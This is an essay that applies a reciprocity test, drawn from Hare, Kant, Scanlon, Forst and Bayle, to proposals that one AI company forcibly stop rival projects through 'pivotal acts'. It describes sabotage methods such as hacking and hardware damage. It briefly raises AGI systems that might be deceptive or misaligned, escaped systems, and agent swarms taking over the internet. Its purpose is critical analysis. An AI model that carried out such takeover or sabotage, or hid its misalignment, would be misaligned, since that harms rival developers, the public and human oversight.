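# The reciprocity test for unilateral AI enforcement by one company

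## What would it mean for one AI company to enforce limits on all the others?

The reciprocity test is a way to check one actor's claim to authority by supposing that another actor has the same justification and considering whether the same right still seems to follow. Here the test is applied to the view, held by some people, that the first company to build a very powerful and safe AI system should use it to stop every other AI project, by force if necessary.

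The proposal responds to the risk that one careless AI developer can cause a disaster even if another is careful. Several companies and governments are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Many researchers fear that such a system could slip out of human control if its builders have not aligned it, meaning made it reliably pursue what people want. A company that thinks it has solved this problem for its own system therefore still has a strong reason to care what its competitors are doing.

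This discussion uses three imaginary developers as examples. Company A leads the field and believes, on some evidence, that its AI is safe. It is called the claimant because it claims the right to stop the others. Company B is a commercial rival slightly behind A, and its staff believe much the same about their own system. Laboratory C belongs to a foreign state, and its directors also think well of their work.

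### Limits on oneself and limits on others

Unilateral enforcement means that one actor stops or limits other AI projects by force, threat or sabotage, without their consent or a public mandate. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI researcher Andrew Critch uses "forcibly" to cover methods that violate, or threaten to violate, private property or the norms of public communication. His examples include breaking into competitors' computer systems, damaging their hardware, turning the public against them with machine-generated media campaigns, and simple threats. An attack that ruins equipment still counts even if nobody is hurt.

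A pivotal act is a single action that decisively changes the AI situation for the better, such as preventing everyone else from building dangerous AI. Pivotal acts and unilateral enforcement overlap, but either can happen without the other. If Company A disables one of Company B's data centres for a month, that is unilateral enforcement, but it isn't pivotal because B rebuilds. If A invents a defence that makes everyone's dangerous AI harmless and gives it away, that might be pivotal, but A hasn't forced anyone to do anything. Even destroying every AI chip in the world would not be pivotal on its own, since factories could make more. A pivotal act that works by stopping other people has to keep stopping them, so it becomes a standing rule over what everyone else may build.

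AI companies already do several things that can look like enforcing limits on others. One is slowing their own work, which constrains no other company. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pre-training is the long first phase in which a model learns from a very large body of data.

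Lobbying for a law is different again. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, the head of Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the company had shared draft legislation with a small number of congressional offices. Mowshowitz thought the terms were bad, but a bad draft still has to pass Congress, where a rival can lobby against it. Company B would have no similar recourse if its data centre were wrecked. The line between lobbying and force is not always clear, however. Critch counts a mass media campaign as forcible even if competitors would eventually close "by legal means", because the campaign itself abuses public communication.

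Finally, a company may defend its own systems, so A may lock out an intruder who came from B's network. But if A then disables B's machines so that B can never try again, A has begun to decide what B may own and run.

### The argument for forcible shutdown

Critch set out the case for forcible shutdown in order to refute it, having heard it, by that account, from dozens of people. At least a dozen of them were not joking. It has three steps:

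1. AGI is dangerous, and could cause human extinction unless its builders align it very carefully.
2. If the first group to build AGI makes a safe one but lets other projects keep running, one of those projects will probably build an unsafe AGI in the end, with extinction as the result.
3. Therefore the first group, once it trusts its AGI to follow instructions, should use it to build the means of destroying other groups' hardware, and should use those means.

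Critch accepted the first step. Critch also accepted the second, but would replace "the group allows" with "the world allows". Under the original wording, the first developer is already responsible for everyone else's conduct, so it would be negligent if it stood by. The amendment makes preventing disaster the duty of the world at large and leaves open who should carry it out.

Critch thinks the third step does not follow, because having an AGI does not oblige anyone to use it directly against other projects. A company on the way to AGI will probably develop other startling capabilities first. It can show these to influential outsiders who doubted that they were possible or worrying, and those outsiders can then help bring in regulation. In Critch's view, the mistake is assuming that the technologists must do everything themselves.

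The first two steps establish at most that somebody ought to stop dangerous projects. To reach the third, a defender must also show that nobody else will do it in time, that an attack by the leading developer would work without unacceptable harm, and that this developer is entitled to carry it out. Critch's short rebuttal disputes the first of these claims, as did most of the replies.

One commenter answered that people who talk about pivotal acts are imagining a world like the present one, in which most organisations do not share their fear of AGI. Telling them that the job belongs to the United Nations does not help if they cannot persuade the United Nations to care. "Humanity should do X", the commenter wrote, "is not a plan." In the commenter's view, these people are much more pessimistic than Critch about gathering evidence and using it to move global institutions, which is not a fallacy.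 The same commenter agreed that advocating aggressive unilateral action does harm. Another reader suspected that most supporters would concede that a pivotal act is unlikely to succeed, but think regulation is even less likely to.

Pessimists cite gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them. There is no worldwide ban on it, even though governments know what a plague looks like and there is little commercial interest in the experiments. Pessimists see no reason to expect better for AI, where the hazard is harder to see and the money is enormous. The comparison is weak in one respect, because an AI system that could overthrow a government threatens states themselves, and states tend to react faster to that kind of threat than to a laboratory accident.

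Another commenter thought Critch had conceded too much by accepting the second step. While other projects continued, a safe and very capable AI might protect people by supplying vaccines against engineered viruses, deterring attacks, or helping rivals reach agreements. Whether that would be enough depends on how much powerful AI favours attack over defence, which nobody in the exchange could settle.

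Events since 2022 give some support to each side. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, complained that in the several years Congress can take to act, AI can go from an amusing toy to what he calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter. That is very nearly the pessimists' premise that governments will act too late, though Amodei was arguing for better policy. The same month, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, Anthropic urged its rivals and partners to help build a multilateral regime of AI arms control. By the autumn, the White House had taken steps towards an incident-reporting hotline with China. A hotline does not stop a reckless project, so the pessimists' premise still holds, though it is somewhat weaker than in 2022.

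### Who should hold the off switch

Under the heading "It Matters Who Does Things", Critch's essay also argues that AGI developers should not be the ones who plan and build tools for disabling AI hardware. Critch thinks humanity should develop such tools for emergency use against a system that has escaped onto the internet or an irresponsible nation that is building AGI unsafely. The disagreement with the three-step argument is therefore far more about who acts than about the use of force.

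Critch's reasons are mostly about consequences. Invading other people's property is risky in itself, and having an AGI direct the invasion adds the risk that it is deceptive or misaligned in ways its owners have not noticed. Even intending to invade would frighten other developers and push them to race. These reasons imply that the same act does less good, or more harm, when an AI company performs it, but they do not yet imply that a company that could avoid those side effects would have any right to go ahead.

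### Inference and stated policy in 2026

Critch wrote in 2022 that the successful laboratories did not seem to hold the pivotal-act philosophy, but in late 2026 at least one critic thought that Anthropic, a leading company, did. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, describes what its writer takes to be the company's plan. Anthropic would race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause there to "burn its lead" on alignment research, then complete the intelligence explosion (a rapid run of AI systems improving AI systems) and "gamble on a pivotal act".

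Burning a lead is an established idea, which Alexander (2026) explains in *Against SURA* as a fallback if the world fails to agree on a global pause. Safety-minded companies stop for as long as their lead over the nearest reckless competitor lasts, spend the time on alignment research with the help of very advanced AI, and at the last possible moment release a superintelligence they hope is aligned. Alexander would prefer the global pause but finds it hard to think of a better plan if none comes. This version ends with the release, and CA23 adds a pivotal act at the end when describing Anthropic.

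CA23 calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but lists points in its favour. Lasting safety from extinction is very hard to reach, and this is one of the few plans anyone has laid out in full. It might be the best plan if the risk of misalignment were negligible. CA23 also suggests that people today are not very moral, which could give Anthropic a motive for accumulating power. It says that Anthropic's models behave better than OpenAI's and that the company has some influence on competitors' safety practices. Commercial success also brings influence over policy. The first objection to the plan is practical, since on present trends Anthropic would have less than a month of lead to use up.

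These points all concern whether the strategy is a good one. CA23 also infers that Anthropic has adopted it. The post speaks of a "revealed strategy", after the economists' notion of revealed preference, in which an observer works out what people want from what they choose. Anthropic's conduct bears on the racing part of the strategy, since Amodei concedes that a leading company accelerates the field, and Anthropic is by most accounts in front. But Anthropic has never been in a position to commit a pivotal act or decline to, so its past choices cannot show what it would do, and a claim about that part of the strategy needs other evidence.

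Amodei's stated policy relies on voluntary steps, agreements and legislation rather than enforcement by one company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), he proposed that AI companies slow down in three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators employee-like access to check its safety practices. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law would prevent this. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Lotz (2026) reported on the follow-up essay on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. That essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), named five principles for a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded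 evaluators, a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing of the most advanced models. The training delay was one of several voluntary steps in the same direction.

Amodei also says that the company's "Race to the Top" means showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition for staff and customers to spread them. He denies that it means hurrying to build safe AI before others build the unsafe kind. He comes close to the forcible-shutdown argument in one sentence of the essay, where he writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", but he proposes to do this through export controls and diplomacy, which governments carry out.

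A public statement cannot disprove a claim about hidden intentions, since a company that planned to disable its rivals would be unlikely to announce it. Silence about such a plan is not evidence for it either. The fair reading is that Anthropic says it wants legislation and self-restraint, while one critic expects it to carry out the pivotal act.

The question would matter even if CA23 were wrong about Anthropic, because AI companies may be getting closer to having the means to enforce limits on each other. In September, Amodei worried that within six to twelve months a misaligned swarm of AI agents could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked machines. A company that controlled agents with that capability could use them to interfere with its competitors.

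### Doing good, being permitted, having authority

Suppose that Company A could disable the machines on which Company B trains its models, and that B's next model would be dangerous. Whether the attack would do good depends on how things would go with and without it, counting retaliation and the chance that A has misjudged B. Whether the attack is permitted depends on whether a legal or moral rule forbids it. A also may or may not have authority, meaning a right to decide the matter for B. If A has that right, B ought to stand down. Otherwise, B may protect its machines and fight back, even if A's plan is wise.

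These questions can have different answers in ordinary cases. When A publishes sound evidence that B's model is unsafe, A does good and breaks no rule, but B remains free to dispute the evidence and carry on. When a lawful regulator orders B to halt a project that was in fact harmless, the order does no good, but B should appeal against it rather than ignore it. When a passer-by breaks a window to pull a child out of a burning house, she does good, and most people would say that she was permitted to do it, but not that she may now inspect the neighbours' homes for fire hazards.

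A single approving word can easily blur the distinction. Critch's essay at first recommended "legitimate" regulatory efforts, and a commenter objected with the example of a home-made COVID test. A critic could say that the test does not work, that it has bad side effects, or that the regulator has not approved it. Calling it "not legitimate" makes each complaint seem to imply the others. Critch agreed and changed the phrase to refer to "a broader base of consensual actors".

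The question of who has authority has already come up over plans much milder than sabotage. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts Amodei's warning that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, then asks who should do the pacing and whether the AI industry should police itself at all. Karpf can agree with Amodei about the danger and still reject him as the person to address it.

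Even if a rival is reckless and an attack on it would work, Company A therefore still needs a warrant, meaning a general ground for claiming that it is authorized to act. The three-step argument provides one possible warrant, which is that Company A's system is safe, its rival's will not be, and no government will act in time. But the chief executive of Company B and the director of Laboratory C could each make the same argument for their own organization.

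## How is the reciprocity test carried out?

The reciprocity test applies older arguments from moral philosophy to a plan for unilateral enforcement. It has six steps:

1. State the plan, including who would act, against whom and by what means.
2. Extract the warrant that the claimant relies on.
3. Remove proper names from the warrant, along with words such as "we" and "our" that do the same job.
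4. Put Company B in Company A's place, and then Laboratory C, each with beliefs as sincere as A's.
5. Ask whether the act still seems authorized.
6. If it does not, name the difference between the developers that explains why.

Suppose Company A learns that Company B has started training a large new model. A's safety staff study whatever they can find out about the model and judge that it will probably get out of control and cause a catastrophe. They see no sign that any government will intervene in time. A's engineers then break into B's data centre and stop the training run.

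When a reporter asks what gave A the right to disable B's training run, A's chief executive answers that A judged B was about to cause a catastrophe and that nobody else was going to stop it. With the names removed, her justification is that a developer may disable another's training run if it sincerely judges that the run is likely to cause a catastrophe and that no government will act in time.

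The next step is to reverse the roles. B's staff have studied A's latest run with about as much care and reached the same conclusion, so the warrant would let them break into A's data centre. It would also let Laboratory C break in, whose directors think both companies are reckless. C is worth adding because A's executives may partly trust B's engineers, some of whom used to work for them, but are unlikely to trust a foreign ministry.

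If A's chief executive denies that B and C would be authorized, she has to say how A differs. If she says that A has a better safety team, she adds that condition to the warrant and repeats the test, since B and C may believe that their own teams are better. The process ends when she accepts that the others could hold the same right, finds a difference that withstands the test, or runs out of differences.

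### Three standards for the swapped case

Whether B's attack "seems authorized" depends on the standard. The standard could be whether A is being consistent, whether every developer could adopt A's principle, or whether the people subjected to it could accept it.

**Consistency.** The British philosopher R. M. Hare held that a moral judgment about one case commits the speaker to the same judgment about every case like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* retells his example of a creditor who could have his debtor jailed but owes money to someone with the same power over him. The creditor can decide to jail his debtor without making a moral judgment. But if he says he *ought* to, he accepts a principle under which his own creditor should jail him, which he probably doesn't want. Hare thought the argument still worked if the creditor owed nothing, because the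 principle also covers what should happen if he did.

By this standard, A's chief executive may call the break-in authorized only if she would say the same of B's attack on A in a matching situation. Which company is A and which is B cannot make a difference. Most executives would balk at this, but one who thinks extinction is close might sincerely prefer a world in which any alarmed developer can stop any other, including her own company. Hare called a person who holds to an ideal at the expense of his own interests a "fanatic", and at first admitted that the argument could not persuade such a person.

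Hare later tried to close this gap by treating ideals as preferences and weighing them impartially against everyone else's. That turned the argument into a form of utilitarianism, and many philosophers doubted that merely using the word "ought" could commit anyone to that view. Without this addition, the consistency standard depends only on what A is willing to accept, regardless of B's opinion.

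**General adoption.** Immanuel Kant's formula of universal law tells people to act only on a maxim (a principle of action) that they can will as a universal law. Timmons explains in *Decision Procedures, Moral Criteria, and the Problem of Relevant Descriptions* that a maxim can fail in two ways. People cannot conceive of some maxims as universal laws without contradiction. They can conceive of others as universal laws but cannot will them without their will contradicting itself.

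It is easy to conceive of a world in which every developer disables any run it judges catastrophic. Whether A could will such a world depends on A's goal. If A wants to finish its own AI and use it to protect everyone, an attack by B or C would ruin the plan. A would then be willing the defeat of its own purpose, which is the contradiction under one interpretation that the philosopher Christine Korsgaard discusses. But if A only wants dangerous runs to stop, mutual sabotage might suit it, since few runs of any kind would survive.

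Korsgaard also warns that the contradiction arises when everyone adopts the maxim, so it does not show that the maxim contradicts itself. She treats the formula as a check on whether the reasons in a maxim are sufficient. If A's judgment that a run is catastrophic were enough to authorize sabotage, B's and C's judgments would be enough too.

A could reply that nobody else is planning to break into data centres, so an imaginary world of saboteurs is irrelevant. The legal philosopher Liam Murphy makes a similar objection to rule consequentialism, which judges acts by the rules that would have the best effects, and to one version of contractualism. Lawmakers can judge a rule by its effects because enforcement ensures that most people comply, but moral theorists have no reason to assume any particular level of compliance. Murphy thinks the effects of compliance that won't happen are morally irrelevant.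 The objection is weaker here than in most cases, because B and C would probably find out about A's attack and might well copy it.

**Acceptability to those subjected.** Under T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, people affected by a principle can object to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, Scanlon holds that an act is wrong if it would violate any set of principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. Disliking a principle is not enough to reject it. An objector must compare her burden with the burdens the alternatives would place on others, and withdraw her objection if every alternative would leave somebody else worse off than this one leaves her.

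B's shareholders therefore can't reject A's warrant just because they would lose money, if the alternative is someone's death. But the warrant allows an attack whenever a developer *judges* that a run is catastrophic, and some of those judgments will be wrong. B could propose requiring outside experts to confirm the danger first. If there is time for that, the stricter rule would protect nearly as many people with fewer mistaken attacks, and B could reasonably reject A's looser one.

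Scanlon also allows objections that don't depend on the size of the harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a lawn that will survive as long as nine people in ten keep off it. If a rule lets only a privileged racial minority walk on the grass, everyone else can reject it, even if they would prefer that nobody walked there. B might object in the same way to a warrant that lets A halt everyone's training except its own, even if B would willingly join a general halt. This objection is weaker if A is exempt for a relevant reason, such as proven safety, because the lawn rule exempts people for an arbitrary reason, their race.

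People outside the industry could also object. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, debris from an aeroplane kills an Amish farmer who lives under a flight path but gains nothing from air travel. Similarly, someone who never uses AI could object both to B's dangerous model and to the war that A might start by attacking C.

The German philosopher Rainer Forst is more concerned with who rules whom. In *Justice, Democracy and the Right to Justification* (2014), he argues that people have a basic right to demand reasons from those who hold power over them. His book *The Right to Justification* sets two criteria for those reasons. Reciprocity means that nobody may claim a standing they deny to others, and generality means that the reasons must hold for everyone concerned. Forst calls rule without such reasons domination. He accepts that a dictatorship meeting everyone's basic needs could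 be better in some ways than a destitute democracy, but denies that it would be more just.

A's enforcement could likewise make everybody safer and still be domination. As worded, A's warrant fails Forst's standard, because A decides on its own private judgment and B cannot demand reasons before the engineers arrive. Forst's argument applies most clearly to ongoing control over what other people may build. A single emergency intervention is a harder case, because A might not control anyone afterwards.

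Besch objects in *Forst on Reciprocity of Reasons* that Forst's reciprocity requirement depends on an idea of reasonableness that leads to a vicious regress. Roughly, B's objection counts only if it is reasonable, but the standard of reasonableness needs a justification that everyone can accept, and so does the standard for judging that justification. A critic of A who relies on Forst therefore still has to defend a view of which objections are reasonable.

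If A's chief executive would honestly let B sabotage A, she meets the consistency standard, may meet the general-adoption standard, and fails the acceptability standard. The acceptability standard matters most for a claim to authority, because A's willingness to live under its own rule gives B no reason to obey it.

### Evidence that people reason this way

Some people who have never read Kant use the general-adoption standard. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) ran five studies on threshold problems, in which a few people can do something harmlessly but many people cannot. They argue that "What if everybody *felt free* to do that?" is a better question than the familiar "What if everybody did that?", so what matters is how many people would want to do it. Society would collapse if everybody became a dentist, but there is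 nothing wrong with being a dentist, because few people want to be one.

In one study, participants read a story about twenty holidaymakers fishing in a lake. A powerful new hook comes on the market. If fewer than three people use it, no harm results, but if more than seven do, the fish will be gone by the end of the summer. John, one of the twenty, wants to use the hook and knows that none of the others will. In one version, the others have no interest in it, while in the other, all nineteen would like to use it but hold back for the sake of the fish.

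John's fishing has the same real effect in both cases, but 76% of participants found it acceptable when nobody else was interested, compared with 44% when everybody was. The analysis covered 608 people, after the researchers excluded almost 400 who failed control questions.

To test whether participants were only picking up a local custom from the people who held back, Levine and colleagues gave 250 people a story in which all the neighbours were interested in the hook but stuck to traditional fishing on principle. John's using the hook was acceptable to 51% of participants when heavy use would destroy the fish and to 93% when it would do no damage, although the neighbours behaved the same way in both cases.

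Another study is relevant to Korsgaard's idea of thwarted purposes. John now runs a tour boat and wants to use a new engine oil. If everyone used the oil, the fish would die, but his tours would continue, so general adoption wouldn't defeat his purpose. Participants were still much less likely to approve when the fishermen wanted the oil too (42%, against 71% when they did not). They were apparently thinking about everyone on the lake, which is closer to Scanlon's concern for other people's burdens than to Korsgaard's idea.

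The researchers also put their account into a formula for the probability that someone will find an act acceptable:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

U(0) measures how well things go if nobody does the act, and U(n) measures how well they go if all *n* people who want to do it go ahead. The probability falls as the loss from U(0) to U(n) grows. The number τ represents how strongly that loss affects people's judgments, and β represents a general leaning towards permitting or forbidding.

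This kind of reasoning is common but far from universal. When the researchers asked each participant about six different numbers of interested people, 55% always approved of John's act and 18% never did. The other 27% changed their answers, mostly around the point where the fish would start to suffer. In judging the first story they heard, children aged four to eleven were also more lenient when only one child wanted to take a stone from a shared path. But 79% of those who heard both versions answered them the same way. Among the rest, 26 switched in the predicted direction and 11 in the opposite one.

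A's sabotage also differs from John's hook because it harms B immediately. In the first of the five studies, 77% of responses accepted "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" as a good explanation of why threshold cases were wrong. For direct harms such as hitting someone, 52% accepted that explanation, while 90% accepted the simpler one that the act had harmed somebody. People may therefore condemn A's attack without considering what B or C might do.

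*Contractualist Moral Cognition*, a later review, groups universalization with other ways of working out what everyone could agree to. Levine and colleagues do not settle whether their participants were looking for a rule everyone would agree to or the rule with the best results. Either way, the experiments are evidence about how some people think, and people can share a mistaken habit of reasoning.

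Levine and colleagues also raise the problem of deciding which rule to universalize. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule might be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on 17 July.

### When the description fits only one company

Company A can pass the test by wording its warrant so that nobody else qualifies. Its lawyers could write that a developer may disable a rival's run if it has more than 4,000 staff, came first in last spring's safety rankings and has two physicists among its founders. This wording contains no proper names, but B and C don't meet the conditions, so A never has to consider what they would do with the same right.

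This is a version of a classic objection to Kant. Anscombe (1958), in *Modern Moral Philosophy*, wrote that his rule about universalizable maxims is "useless without stipulations" about which descriptions of an act are relevant. She thought Kant was so strict about lying that it never occurred to him to describe a lie as anything but a lie, for instance as a lie told in particular circumstances. Timmons explains that any act fits a vast number of true descriptions, and that the result of a universality test depends on which one is chosen. Onora O'Neill adds in *Acting on Principle* (2013, first published in 1975) that every theory that places a condition on principles and claims to guide action faces this problem.

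A's critics can exploit this as easily as A can. The break-in was an attempt to prevent a catastrophe, and it was also damage to a competitor's property. Almost everyone would accept a principle of preventing catastrophes but not one of wrecking competitors' equipment, so whoever chooses the wording could decide the result in advance.

A ban on proper names is the easiest restriction to defend, but it achieves little because, as Timmons points out, a description in universal terms may still pick out one person. Hare calls a rule *universal* if it refers to no individuals, and *general* to the extent that it covers a wide class of people or acts. "Always give true evidence on oath" is as universal as "always tell the truth" but much less general. The lawyers' warrant is also universal, even though it covers only one company.

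One could therefore also require general wording. That would remove the physicists and the safety rankings, but it might also remove details that matter. A warrant worded only as "people may stop dangerous projects by force" doesn't distinguish a police officer with a court order from a vigilante. O'Neill (1998) argues in *Universalism in ethics* that abstraction is not a fault in itself. "Pay your debts" is a useful principle even though it doesn't specify how to pay. But a short rule helps only if it leaves out the right details, and we can't identify those just by aiming for brevity.

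In her earlier book, O'Neill proposed testing the principle on which the agent really acts. One can ask whether A would have called off the attack if its founders had been chemists. If not, their training was no part of A's reason and has no place in the warrant. This is a good way to catch conditions added afterwards. The drawback, which O'Neill accepted, is that people deceive themselves and misunderstand their situation. By her own account, the resulting theory can help agents to decide rightly but cannot show whether the act itself is right. Outsiders also struggle to find out what A's principle was, as the guesswork about Anthropic's strategy in CA23 illustrates.

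Hare relied on role reversal to discourage artificial distinctions. A may treat the safety rankings as decisive only if it would accept defeat by another company that ranked first. Role reversal works well against vanity, but it depends on A answering honestly and cannot stop a fanatic who would accept the defeat.

A more direct approach would be to admit only morally relevant features. Timmons thinks Kant could do this with another of his principles, which requires people to treat humanity always as an end and never merely as a means. Facts about how an act affects people's capacity to reason and choose would then belong in the maxim, and most other facts would not. But the test would no longer be neutral, because, as Hare warned, when we decide which features are relevant, "we are already in the moral business". A may consider its safety record relevant while B thinks only a public mandate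 would be, and the test cannot settle the dispute if each supplies its own list.

A public criterion avoids some of these problems. It is a condition that is stated before anyone knows who will meet it and that someone other than the claimant can check. A could not add its own head count to the criterion afterward, and B could check whether A qualified. But A would have to ignore sound evidence that it could not disclose, and nobody could act on a danger that the criterion's writers had not foreseen.

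No single restriction removes the problem, but the test is still useful. The claimant can be as specific as it likes if it explains why each condition should matter to somebody who doesn't meet it. A's chief executive would find that very hard to do for the physicists, but she could make a serious case for the safety record. Her critics could then dispute that case instead of the wording.

### What a failed test establishes

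If A's warrant fails, the ground A gave does not single it out as the developer with the right to act. A then has to add a relevant difference to that ground, grant the same right to B and C, or stop claiming authority on that ground.

Failing the test shows that the ground A gave does not establish that B had to stand down. It does not show that the attack was wrong all things considered. If B's model really was about to kill people, the break-in did a great deal of good and may even have been permissible, as it was for the passer-by to break the window. A might also have some other warrant, such as a lawful request from a government.

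A can also pass the test without establishing that it alone may keep the others in check. It can meet the consistency standard by conceding that B and C have the same right, in which case each of the three developers could disable the other two. Kant would have had a further doubt, since he denied that one party's will alone could bind everyone else.

A may still complain that the test gives too much weight to sincere belief. In *Kantian Maxims and Lying*, the philosopher Alexander Pruss distinguishes a maxim about what to do *when* certain circumstances hold from one about what to do when you *believe* they hold, and argues that Kant's maxims typically take the first form. A could reword its warrant to let a developer disable a run only if the run really is likely to cause a catastrophe. If B is mistaken about A's run, B has no right to disable it, however sincere its staff are. But B's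 staff will think they meet this condition too. Pierre Bayle raised the same difficulty in the seventeenth century against Christians who thought that being right entitled them to persecute.

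## Is "but we are right" an answer to the test?

Company A's chief executive could answer the test with the reworded warrant, which lets a developer attack a rival only if the rival really is dangerous. On her account, B's next model would cause a catastrophe, A's is safe, and B's staff are wrong about both. It then doesn't matter that B and Laboratory C would give the same justification, because theirs would be false.

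John Calvin gave this answer about religious persecution. He defended Geneva's 1553 burning of Michael Servetus for heresy, and had to consider whether he was also authorizing Catholic rulers to suppress Protestants. He replied that Catholic persecution was impermissible because Protestants were in the right, according to John Kilcullen and Chandran Kukathas's introduction to Bayle's *A Philosophical Commentary on These Words of the Gospel, Luke 14.23*.

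### Bayle's reciprocity argument

Bayle was a French Protestant living in Rotterdam. In 1685 Louis XIV revoked the edict that had protected Protestants. Bayle's brother Jacob died that year in a French prison, where the authorities were holding him because they could not catch Bayle himself. French Catholics defended forced conversion with a parable in Luke's Gospel, in which the host of a feast tells his servant to compel reluctant guests to come in. Bayle published the *Commentary* anonymously in 1686 to show that Christ could not have meant the command literally.

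One of his arguments grants the persecutors their command and then derives an absurdity from it. Solère (2016), in *The Coherence of Bayle’s Theory of Toleration*, sets it out in five steps:

1. Suppose that God ordered Christians to convert others by force.
2. The purpose of the order is to protect and expand the true church.
3. But each sect believes that it is the true church.
4. Therefore each sect will persecute all the others, including the one that really is the true church.
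5. Therefore the order may destroy the true church, which defeats its purpose.

The fourth step relies on what Solère calls the symmetry principle. Every sect is convinced that it is the true church, so every sect would take an order addressed to the true church as meant for itself. Bayle's argument requires only that the sects be equally convinced, not that they be equally right. He concluded that a God who could foresee the result would never have given the order.

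The same argument can be made about AI. Suppose that whoever has built a safe system ought to disable everyone else's, so that the safe one survives. Companies A, B and C each believe that theirs is the safe one. If they all act on the principle, they may disable the only safe system.

Two of the steps are weaker in this version. There is no all-knowing lawgiver, so a bad result does not prove that nobody issued the rule. Still, anyone who recommends the rule in public can foresee that B and C will read it too. The fourth step is weaker because it is a prediction about behaviour, and B might think itself entitled to attack A but hold back for fear of prison or retaliation.

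### "Only the true church has the right"

Bayle's opponents rejected the symmetry. They said God had given the right to persecute to the true church alone, and heretics who persecuted were usurping it. Solère calls this the asymmetry principle, and it is the simplest form of asymmetry claim. A's executive makes the same claim, with "the safe developer" in place of "the true church".

Bayle was indignant that the same deed could be a virtue when the orthodox did it to heretics and a crime when heretics did it to the orthodox. But that alone does not refute the claim, because whether a deed is right can depend on who does it and to whom. A jailer may lawfully lock up a convicted murderer, while a kidnapper who locks up a child commits a crime. Bayle needed a reason to think that the mistaken sects would have the same duty as the true one, and he found it in conscience.

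Bayle used "conscience" to mean a person's own judgment about what she ought to do, given what she takes God's law to be. He argued that acting against it is always wrong, even if she has misunderstood the law, because as far as she can tell she is choosing to disobey God. He gave the example of a landowner who orders his servants to kill the wolves on his estate. Some mishear and kill the foxes. Others understand the order but protect the wolves. A reasonable master would be angrier with the second group.

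Suppose God has ordered everyone to establish the truth by fire and sword, and a Socinian (a member of a sect that denied the Trinity) hears the order. He can fight for Socinianism, do nothing, or help its enemies. He will regard the last two as disobedience, so he has to fight. Bayle's opponents pointed out that he could also convert to the true religion and fight for that. Bayle agreed that this would be best. But the Socinian cannot do it until he recognizes that religion as true.

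This part of the argument does not depend on God or sin. B's chief executive can follow the rule "the safe developer should stop the others" only by relying on her own evidence about who is safe. If that evidence is misleading, she will break the rule while doing her best to follow it.

Bayle's opponents could still say that heretics were to blame for being mistaken. Bayle answered with the idea of invincible ignorance, which is ignorance that a person could not have overcome by honest inquiry. Both sides agreed that it excused mistakes of fact, as when a woman sleeps with an impostor whom she takes for her husband. Bayle extended the excuse to doctrines such as the Trinity, which he thought reason could not settle. If God really had commanded persecution, an honest heretic would therefore do a good deed by persecuting the true church. Bayle thought this was absurd and concluded that God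 had given no such command.

### The sincere persecutor

Bayle's respect for conscience seems to give persecutors an excuse. He says that people must follow even a mistaken conscience. If a fanatic sincerely but wrongly believes that God ordered persecution, then the fanatic must persecute, and Bayle's book against persecution ends up defending it. According to Solère, many commentators think this objection is fatal.

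Solère thinks they have run together two parts of the book. When Bayle says that a heretic might persecute innocently, he is still supposing, for the sake of argument, that God ordered persecution. Without that order, persecution is wrong in itself, because it forces people to act against their own consciences. For Bayle, an act is virtuous only if it is good in itself *and* the agent's conscience approves of it. Solère ranks the possibilities from best to worst:

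| The act in itself | The agent's conscience | Bayle's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Good | Approves | Virtuous |
| Bad | Approves | A sin |
| Good | Forbids | A worse sin |
| Bad | Forbids | The worst sin |

A fanatic whose conscience tells him to persecute is obliged to do so but still does wrong, which puts him in the second row. If he spared his victims against his conscience, he would be in the third. Bayle writes that it does not follow that such people "act without Sin, because they act by Conscience".

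It seems unfair that someone could be guilty whatever he does. Solère replies that this idea was common in the seventeenth century, and that the fanatic is responsible for having formed such a conscience. The fanatic might plead invincible ignorance. Bayle called this the most embarrassing objection to his theory, but he rejected it. He thought reason could not settle disputes about the Trinity, but that anyone who used it carefully could see that forcing consciences is wrong. A persecutor who had not seen this had either neglected to inquire or given in to hatred.

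In their summary of Bayle's replies, Kilcullen and Kukathas put more weight on his doubt that persecutors are really sincere, and on the duty to argue with them while keeping them from doing harm. But on both readings, the fanatic's sincerity gives him no claim to be left alone, and a magistrate may stop him as he would stop a murderer.

The same distinctions apply to Company A. Its chief executive may feel bound to attack B, and she may deserve some credit for acting on her convictions. The attack can still be wrong, and B and the police may still be entitled to stop her. A critic who uses the reciprocity test therefore need not say that B or C would be right to attack A, because equal sincerity gives the three developers at most an equal excuse.

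Bayle ultimately answers the objection by saying that he is right about persecution and the persecutors are wrong. Most people at the time disagreed with him, including his fellow Protestant Pierre Jurieu, who thought persecution was justified in defence of the true faith. So Bayle also relies on a version of "but we are right". His version is more acceptable because he offers his opponents a long book of reasons and leaves the use of force to magistrates, whose job is to protect everyone, instead of giving it to any church that agrees with him.

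A could reply that B's model is much more like murder than heresy. Bayle would agree that murder may be stopped by force, but he gave that task to the magistrate, and in this analogy A is another sect.

### Locke, Proast and the right to judge

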